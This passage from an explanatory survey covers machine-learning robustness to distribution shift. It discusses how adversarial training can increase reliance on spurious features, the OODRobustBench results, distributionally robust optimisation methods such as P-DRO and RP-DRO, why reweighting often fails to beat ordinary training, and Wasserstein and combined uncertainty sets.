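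Suppose that a core feature and a spurious feature both always equal the right answer in the training data. A model that puts a weight of 1 on the core feature then makes the same predictions there as one that puts a weight of ½ on each. If an attacker can add any perturbation δ with ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε, they can move the first model's output by ε, but the second's by only √(¼ + ¼)·ε, or about 0.71ε. If the limit is ‖δ‖₁ ≤ ε, the second figure is 0.5ε. Adversarial training therefore favours the second model, because the same perturbation budget has less effect when the weight is spread over more features. But if the two features no longer match in the test distribution, half of the second model's prediction depends on the spurious one.

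A limit on ‖δ‖∞ gives no such advantage in this example, because the attacker can change every feature by ε at once. Both models' outputs move by ε. A spurious feature does help if it has a larger scale. If its values are three times as large, a weight of ⅓ is enough, and the attacker can move the output by only ε/3. In realistic data the features don't match perfectly, so relying on spurious ones reduces accuracy somewhat, but adversarial training still leads the model to rely on them once ε is large enough.

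To check this on real networks, Moayeri and colleagues compared ordinary ImageNet classifiers with twenty adversarially trained ones, ten trained against attacks limited by ‖δ‖₂ and ten against attacks limited by ‖δ‖∞. In one test, they cut objects out of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds from either the same class or a random class. The difference in accuracy between the two shows how much a model depends on the background. This difference was larger than in the ordinary models for nine of the ‖δ‖₂ models and five of the ‖δ‖∞ models. At the largest ‖δ‖₂ budget, random backgrounds lowered accuracy by 18.9%, compared with 9.7% for the ordinary model of the same design.

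A second test used pictures of land birds and water birds. In training, 95% of the birds appeared in front of the expected background, and in the test only half did. All ten ‖δ‖₂ models and six of the ten ‖δ‖∞ models lost more accuracy than the ordinary models on birds in front of the wrong background. The evidence of harm is strong for ‖δ‖₂, the less common limit on the CIFAR-10 leaderboards, and weak for ‖δ‖∞, where the result is close to an even split. The linear model predicts roughly this pattern.

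The harm also depended on the kind of shift. On ImageNet-C, the corruption benchmark by Hendrycks and Dietterich, the adversarially trained models lost about the same proportion of their accuracy as ordinary ones. The benchmark's corruptions, such as fog and blur, affect a ship and the water around it alike. The adversarially trained models lost a larger proportion than ordinary ones on ObjectNet, which contains photos people took of household objects in their own homes, in unusual positions and against unfamiliar backgrounds. ImageNet-C is a collection of local shifts and ObjectNet is a global one, so a developer who tested only on ImageNet-C would have missed the problem.

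Moayeri and colleagues also found the reverse effect. They tinted the CIFAR-10 images slightly red for half the classes and slightly green for the other half, with some exceptions. The more reliably the tint indicated the class, the more accurate the model was under attack, as long as the test images had the same tints. This gain in accuracy was up to four times as large under attack as on clean images. A good score for adversarial robustness can therefore depend on a feature that would disappear under a global shift.

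### Protection that doesn't travel

Many systems face both kinds of shift at once, as when an attacker alters a picture from an unfamiliar source. In *OODRobustBench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested adversarial defences in this situation. They took 706 models trained for robustness and attacked them in the same way as in training, but on corrupted images and new datasets. Accuracy under attack fell by an average of 18 points on CIFAR-10 with a limit on ‖δ‖∞, 20 points on CIFAR-10 with a limit on ‖δ‖₂, and 27 points on ImageNet.

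The loss was partly predictable. Models that were more robust on familiar images were usually more robust on shifted ones too, so progress on the standard benchmark carries over to some extent. Li, Wang and colleagues describe the returns as diminishing, because the most robust models lose the most percentage points. As a proportion, though, the loss can be smaller for a stronger model. The top CIFAR-10 model's accuracy under attack fell from 70.7% to 44.4%, so it kept 63% of its accuracy, while one of the weakest fell from 43.3% to 25.3% and kept 58%.

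A few defences failed badly under a particular shift. One method lost 46 points when the researchers added Gaussian noise to the images before attacking them, while the average model lost 9. Its results on clean images did not reveal this weakness. It ranked 22nd on those images, but 57th once the tests included shifted images and new attacks.

Li, Wang and colleagues used the relation between the two scores to predict that existing methods could reach at most 43% accuracy under attack on shifted ImageNet pictures. They then looked for techniques that beat the prediction, and a few variants of adversarial training showed promise. Extra training data, data augmentation and larger models brought little or no benefit, although extra data had been the most dependable remedy for natural shifts in the tests by Taori and colleagues.

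## Could one training objective cover both kinds of shift?

Defences against local shifts mostly don't help with global ones, but a developer doesn't have to build a separate defence for each. In distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), which can be applied to any shift, the developer chooses a set of test distributions that might occur and trains the model to do as well as possible on the worst of them. If this set could include both misspelled texts and texts on new topics, there would be much less reason to treat the two kinds of shift separately. In theory it can, but it is hard to include both without also including distributions that no model could handle.

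### The worst distribution in the set

Ordinary training minimises the average loss under p. DRO minimises

max over q in Q of (average loss under q)

where Q, the uncertainty set, contains the distributions that the model should be ready for. If the real test distribution is in Q, the model's average loss on it can't exceed this maximum.

Suppose model A has a loss of 1 on news and 5 on Reddit comments, while model B has losses of 2 and 3. If 90% of the training data is news and the rest is Reddit comments, A's average loss is 1.4 and B's is 2.1, so ordinary training selects A. If Q contains one distribution of only news and another of only Reddit comments, A's worst loss is 5 and B's is 3, so DRO selects B.

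Michel requires that Q contain the shifts that matter and that some model do well on every distribution in it. Adding a distribution with all the labels reversed, for instance, would make the objective useless, because the safest model would be one that guesses.

A developer who has labelled data from several groups can put each group's distribution in Q, a method called group DRO. Without such data, Q usually contains every distribution within some distance of p, and the choice of distance determines which shifts Q includes.

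### Sets that only change the weights

Many uncertainty sets limit the likelihood ratio r = q/p, which is how many times more common an example is under q than under p. One kind limits the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log r under q. Another requires r to be at most 1/α everywhere. The maximum expected loss over that set is the average loss on the fraction α of the data with the highest loss.

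These sets handle changes in proportions well. In the earlier example, where two topics go from 50/50 to 51/49, the ratio is at most 1.02 and the KL divergence is 0.0002. When a dialect grows from 5% to 50% of a system's users, the ratio for the dialect is 10 and the KL divergence is 0.83.

The ratio is infinite for any sentence with a typo that never occurred under p, so the KL divergence is infinite even if only one sentence in a million has such a typo. In practice p is a finite training set, so every q in such an uncertainty set only reweights the training examples and cannot include a new misspelling.

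*Unifying Distributionally Robust Optimization via Optimal Transport Theory* (Blanchet, Kuhn and colleagues, 2023) lists several exceptions, divergences that stay finite when q contains new inputs. One is the total variation distance, the share of the data that has to change. A limit of 1% on this distance allows typos in 1% of sentences, but it also allows any other text in their place, so the worst case is the text the model handles worst. If every sentence has a new typo, the distance is 100%, and a limit that high allows every distribution.

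### A language model that only reweights

The worst tenth of a training set may consist largely of mislabeled examples, and preparing a model for those is pointless. Michel considers most of the sets of distributions used in distributionally robust optimization too pessimistic. *Modeling the Second Player in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Michel, Hashimoto and Neubig, 2021) therefore uses a language model to represent the worst-case distribution. This method, P-DRO, became a chapter of Michel's thesis.

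P-DRO trains a classifier together with an adversary, a language model that learns to give high probability to the examples on which the classifier does badly. The adversary trains on the ordinary training examples, each weighted by exp(ℓ/τ), where ℓ is the classifier's loss on that example and τ is a setting. With τ = 1, an example with a loss of 2 counts about 2.7 times as much as one with a loss of 1.

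A language model can write sentences that aren't in the training data, including misspelled ones, but the P-DRO classifier never sees them. Michel and colleagues decided against training it on generated text, because the classifier would learn from invalid examples whenever the adversary wrote something unrealistic. They gave each real training example a weight instead:

weight of (x, y) = (probability under the adversary) / (probability under the same language model before it became an adversary)

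P-DRO therefore never produces a new string. It also does little for typos that are rare in the training data. To choose when to stop training, the method discards adversaries whose estimated KL divergence exceeds log 10 (about 2.3). If typos occur in one training sentence in a thousand and in half the test sentences, the divergence is 2.76, which is over the limit.

Michel's thesis treats DRO as a general framework, but its own DRO methods address one kind of global shift. Michel notes that all their benchmarks involve subpopulation shifts.

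A second method, RP-DRO, does without the language model. Michel, Hashimoto and Neubig (2022), in *Distributionally Robust Models with Parametric Likelihood Ratios*, use an adversary that resembles the classifier and gives each training example a score f. Training proceeds in small batches, and the weights within a batch are

weight of example i = exp(fᵢ) / [exp(f₁) + … + exp(fₙ)]

If two examples have scores of 1 and 0, their weights are 0.73 and 0.27. The adversary adjusts its scores to raise the weighted loss, and a penalty keeps the weights from becoming too unequal.

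Michel and colleagues tested the methods on four datasets. BiasedSST contains sentences from film reviews, with "so," added to the start of some, nearly all of which have the same label. FDCL18 contains tweets that a model has to classify as hateful, abusive, spam or normal, and its groups depend on dialect. Waterbirds shows land and water birds, mostly against the expected background. In CelebA, the task is to recognise hair colour in photographs of celebrities, and blond men make up only 0.85% of the training data. The table gives accuracy on the group where the model does worst.

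| Training | BiasedSST | FDCL18 | Waterbirds | CelebA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 2.2 | 19.6 | 68.3 | 40.3 |
| Worst fraction | 24.4 | 11.2 | 44.7 | 36.0 |
| KL limit | 28.1 | 17.5 | 72.2 | 43.3 |
| P-DRO | 35.0 | 30.3 | Not tested | Not tested |
| RP-DRO | 50.7 | 53.5 | 73.5 | 55.8 |
| Group DRO, with known groups | 67.7 | 55.2 | 85.6 | 89.2 |

Training on the worst fraction did worse than ordinary training on three of the four datasets. Training with a set based on another divergence, chi-squared, stayed within four points of ordinary training on all four. RP-DRO was the best method that wasn't given the groups, but on CelebA it was 33 points behind the one that was. RP-DRO also lowered average accuracy on three datasets, with the largest drop on BiasedSST, from 95.1% to 86.6%.

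These models are fairly small by current standards. The largest are BERT and ResNet-50, a standard image network. The results show that reweighting can work when the groups are already in the training data, but none of the four tests involves a new kind of input.

### Why the weights may not matter

Even for subpopulation shifts, reweighting often does no better than ordinary training. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) cites two comparisons on real-world applications where, in most cases, none of the methods beat ordinary training. It also cites a finding that DRO models lose their advantage if they are trained long enough without regularisation (restrictions that discourage a model from fitting the training data too closely).

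They prove that this should happen in models with more parameters than training examples. The proof is easiest to follow for a linear model. Take one with three weights that starts at (0, 0, 0), and two training examples:

- x₁ = (1, 1, 0), with the correct output 2
- x₂ = (0, 0, 1), with the correct output 3

Each training step changes the weights by a multiple of x₁ plus a multiple of x₂, so the weights always have the form (a, a, b). The only weights of this form that fit both examples exactly are (1, 1, 3). If the developer makes the first example count nine times as much as the second, the model fits the first sooner, but training still ends at (1, 1, 3). The weights (2, 0, 3) also fit both examples, but no reweighting can reach them.

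Zhai and colleagues extend this to very wide neural networks and show that the difference between reweighted and ordinary training disappears as the width grows. Their demonstration uses a linear model and six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. Ordinary training, fixed weights and group DRO all converged to the same model. Regularisation changes the result only if it is strong enough to lower performance on the training data significantly.

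The theorem applies to models trained until they fit every example, so it is consistent with the gains from RP-DRO. A developer can stop training earlier, and P-DRO has a special rule for deciding when. But the theorem means that the benefit of reweighting depends on not fitting the training data completely.

The proof doesn't apply to methods that change the inputs. Suppose a shift sometimes erases the second feature. The developer adds a copy of the first example with that feature erased, (1, 0, 0), and keeps its correct output of 2. Now the only model that fits all three examples is (2, 0, 3), which ignores the second feature. Transforming a training example can therefore lead to a different model even when reweighting can't. Zhai and colleagues conclude that progress requires either methods other than reweighting or new loss functions designed for reweighting.

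### Sets that move the inputs

Uncertainty sets based on Wasserstein distance can include distributions with new inputs, because they limit how far the data move rather than how much their probabilities change. In *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017) write that this allows, "in a sense", for robustness to unseen data. For example, a one-character typo in every sentence moves each sentence by one edit, whether or not the misspelling occurs in the training data.

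If Q contains every distribution that moves no input further than ε and leaves the labels alone, DRO turns into adversarial training. Each input has its own budget, and using it in full on one input leaves just as much for the others. The worst distribution is therefore the one that moves every input to the worst place within its reach:

max over q of (average loss under q) = average under p of [max over x′ within ε of x of ℓ(x′, y; θ)]

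The right-hand side is the adversarial training objective, where the set S of permitted perturbations contains all those within ε. Staib and Jegelka could therefore present DRO as the more general method in *Distributionally Robust Deep Learning as a Generalization of Adversarial Training*.

A limit on the average distance is harder to work with, because the adversary can move some inputs a long way and leave others where they are. Sinha and colleagues replace the limit with a price γ for each unit of cost. For a training example (x, y), the adversary looks for

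φ(x, y) = max over x′ of [ℓ(x′, y; θ) − γ · c(x, x′)]

where c is the cost of moving x to x′, usually the squared distance. Suppose that the loss on one input rises by 6 for every unit of distance. With γ = 1, the adversary moves it 3 units, which adds 18 to the loss at a cost of 9. With γ = 3, it moves the input only 1 unit. If the loss on another input rises by only 2 per unit, the adversary moves that input 1 unit when γ = 1, so vulnerable inputs move further than robust ones.

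If γ is high enough compared with how sharply the loss curves, the expression in brackets has a single peak, and following the gradient leads to it. Sinha and colleagues can then prove that training converges. They also get a guarantee for every distribution within a Wasserstein distance ρ of p:

highest average loss ≤ γρ + (average of φ under p)

If γ is 2, ρ is 0.1 and φ averages 0.5, the average loss can't exceed 0.7 on any of these distributions.

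Their method matched or beat other adversarial training methods against perturbations too small to notice, and took five to ten times as long as ordinary training. But a high γ means a small ρ, so they claim strong guarantees only for "small to moderate" robustness. Finding the worst perturbation efficiently also requires a network whose loss has no sharp corners, which excludes the most common network design of the time.

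In principle, a Wasserstein set with a larger radius would cover changes of topic too, but the labels become impossible to predict long before the radius is that large. In the earlier example, texts on different topics are 100 edits apart. Suppose that these texts are reviews, half of them positive, and that ten edits can reverse a review's sentiment. With an average of five edits per review, an adversary can reverse half the positive reviews and half the negative ones while keeping their old labels. If the altered reviews look like real ones, half the reviews of each sentiment now have the wrong label, and no model can do better than guess. Yet five edits per review are only enough to change the mix of topics from 50/50 to 55/45.

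Counting edits is a poor way to measure distance here, as it was in the attempts to define a local shift. A measure that put texts close together when they differ only in topic, and far apart when they express opposite opinions, would avoid this problem. But a developer who could write down such a measure would already know a great deal about the shift.

### Guaranteed accuracy under a known transformation

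*Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2022) defines distances of this kind for a few simple changes to images. Its certificates cover a model's accuracy on a whole distribution, whereas the interval and voting methods certify one prediction at a time.

As in randomised smoothing, the method adds random noise to each image before the model classifies it, so the model's chance of being right can't differ much between two images that are close together. Let ψ(d) be the largest possible difference for two images at distance d. Then for any q within an average Wasserstein distance ε of p,

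accuracy under q ≥ accuracy under p − ψ(ε)

An attacker gains nothing here by using the budget unevenly, because ψ rises more slowly as distance grows. The maximum loss in accuracy from moving one image by a distance of 2 and leaving another unchanged is no larger than the maximum from moving both by 1. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, ψ(ε) is erf(ε / (2√2σ)), where erf is the error function. If ε is half of σ, accuracy can fall by at most 20 percentage points, so a model with 80% accuracy on noisy images is guaranteed at least 60% after the shift.

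Kumar and colleagues describe a change of colour with three numbers, one each for how much red, green and blue are strengthened or weakened. The distance between two images is the size of the smallest such change that turns one into the other, or infinite if none does. A reddish copy of a cat photograph is therefore close to the original, while a photograph of a dog is infinitely far from it. Even large changes of colour are safe to include, because no distribution within a finite distance replaces the cat with the dog.

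They tested this on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-110. When the noise picked one of the three colour channels at random, the model had a certified accuracy of 87.1% however large the change of colour. Certifying a model took about 25 seconds. The method needs only one noisy copy of each image because it doesn't guarantee any single prediction.

Kumar and colleagues also certified accuracy against adversarial perturbations with a limited average size. The certified accuracy was well above what an undefended model achieved under attack. They acknowledge that fixed distances like theirs may not suit subtler changes, such as those in weather, user preferences or facial expressions.

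Their distance is also infinite between examples with different labels. If the share of cats goes from 50% to 51%, the new distribution is infinitely far from the old one, so the certificate doesn't cover it. The KL divergence has the opposite problem, since it is tiny for this shift and infinite for a new shade of red. The certificates for colour work so well because they cover a transformation specified in advance, as one would expect of a specific defence against a local shift.

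### Moving and reweighting at once

Since one kind of set handles proportions and the other handles new inputs, an obvious step is to combine them. Blanchet, Kuhn and colleagues let the adversary do two things to each training example, which are to move it from x to x′ and to change its weight from 1 to w. The weights have to average 1. The cost for each example is

θ₁ · w · d(x, x′) + θ₂ · (w log w − w + 1)

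where θ₁ is the price of moving and θ₂ the price of reweighting, with 1/θ₁ + 1/θ₂ = 1. If θ₁ is infinite, nothing can move and the method becomes DRO with a KL limit. If θ₂ is infinite, the weights can't change and it becomes Wasserstein DRO.

To see what this achieves, take the two topics again, with both prices set at 2 and distance measured in edits:

| Shift | KL divergence | Average Wasserstein distance | Combined cost |
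| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Topics go from 50/50 to 60/40 | 0.02 | 10 | 0.04 |
| One new typo in every sentence | Infinite | 1 | 2 |
| Both together | Infinite | About 11 | 2.04 |

A budget just over 2 covers the mixture of typos and a changed balance of topics, which neither of the other measures can cover with a reasonable budget. This is the strongest argument for using DRO on both kinds of shift instead of treating them separately. Mixed shifts are common, and a single budget is more convenient than two defences that may interfere with each other.

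However, the combined set keeps the weaknesses of both. A budget of one edit per sentence still lets the adversary turn "not" into "now" and keep the old label. Reweighting can't reach a topic that is missing from the training data, so the adversary still has to move texts a hundred edits to get there. The developer also has to choose θ₁ and θ₂, which means deciding how much local and how much global shift to expect.

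In the worst case under this combined cost, the adversary first moves each example as in the method of Sinha and colleagues, then gives more weight to those where the loss minus the penalty for the move is highest. Blanchet and colleagues show that a standard solver can find this worst case exactly for some simple losses. Their only experiment is an illustration with 32 points in a plane and a linear classifier. As the budget grew, more points crossed to the wrong side of the boundary, and those furthest on the wrong side got the most weight. They didn't train a robust model this way or test one on a real shift.

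*Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis* (Blanchet, Cui and colleagues, 2024) uses the same measure of perturbation size to evaluate existing models. Its stability score is the size of the smallest combined perturbation that raises a model's average loss to a chosen level, so a higher score is better. Changing the penalties on the two kinds of shift can make the score emphasise corrupted inputs or changed proportions.

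The experiments compared three ways of training a small network with 16 hidden units: ordinary training, the adversarial training of Sinha and colleagues, and a reweighting method that gives more weight to high-loss examples. The main task was to predict from 2,000 census records whether a Californian earned more than $50,000. Both robust methods scored higher than ordinary training. Adversarial training was more stable when the score emphasised corrupted inputs, while reweighting was more stable when the score emphasised changed proportions. Results were similar for predicting who had public health insurance and which of several thousand Brazilian Covid patients would die.

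Blanchet and colleagues conclude that a method designed for one type of shift may not generalise to another, and that developers should find out which type their model is most sensitive to. Even under a measure that treats both shifts as one problem, a different defence scored best for each. The test is somewhat circular, since each method did best on the kind of perturbation it trains against. The scores also describe computed worst cases rather than accuracy on data from a real shift.

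Another of their experiments is a partial exception, because a defence that perturbs inputs helped with a subpopulation problem. The income model was 82% accurate overall but only 72% accurate for the racial group it handled worst, and the feature for "American Indian" was among the most sensitive by their measure. When they trained the network against perturbations of that feature alone, accuracy for the worst-off group improved markedly, and by more than when they perturbed all the racial features. This probably worked because the model had been relying on a feature it should have ignored, and changing that feature while keeping the label teaches a model to ignore it.
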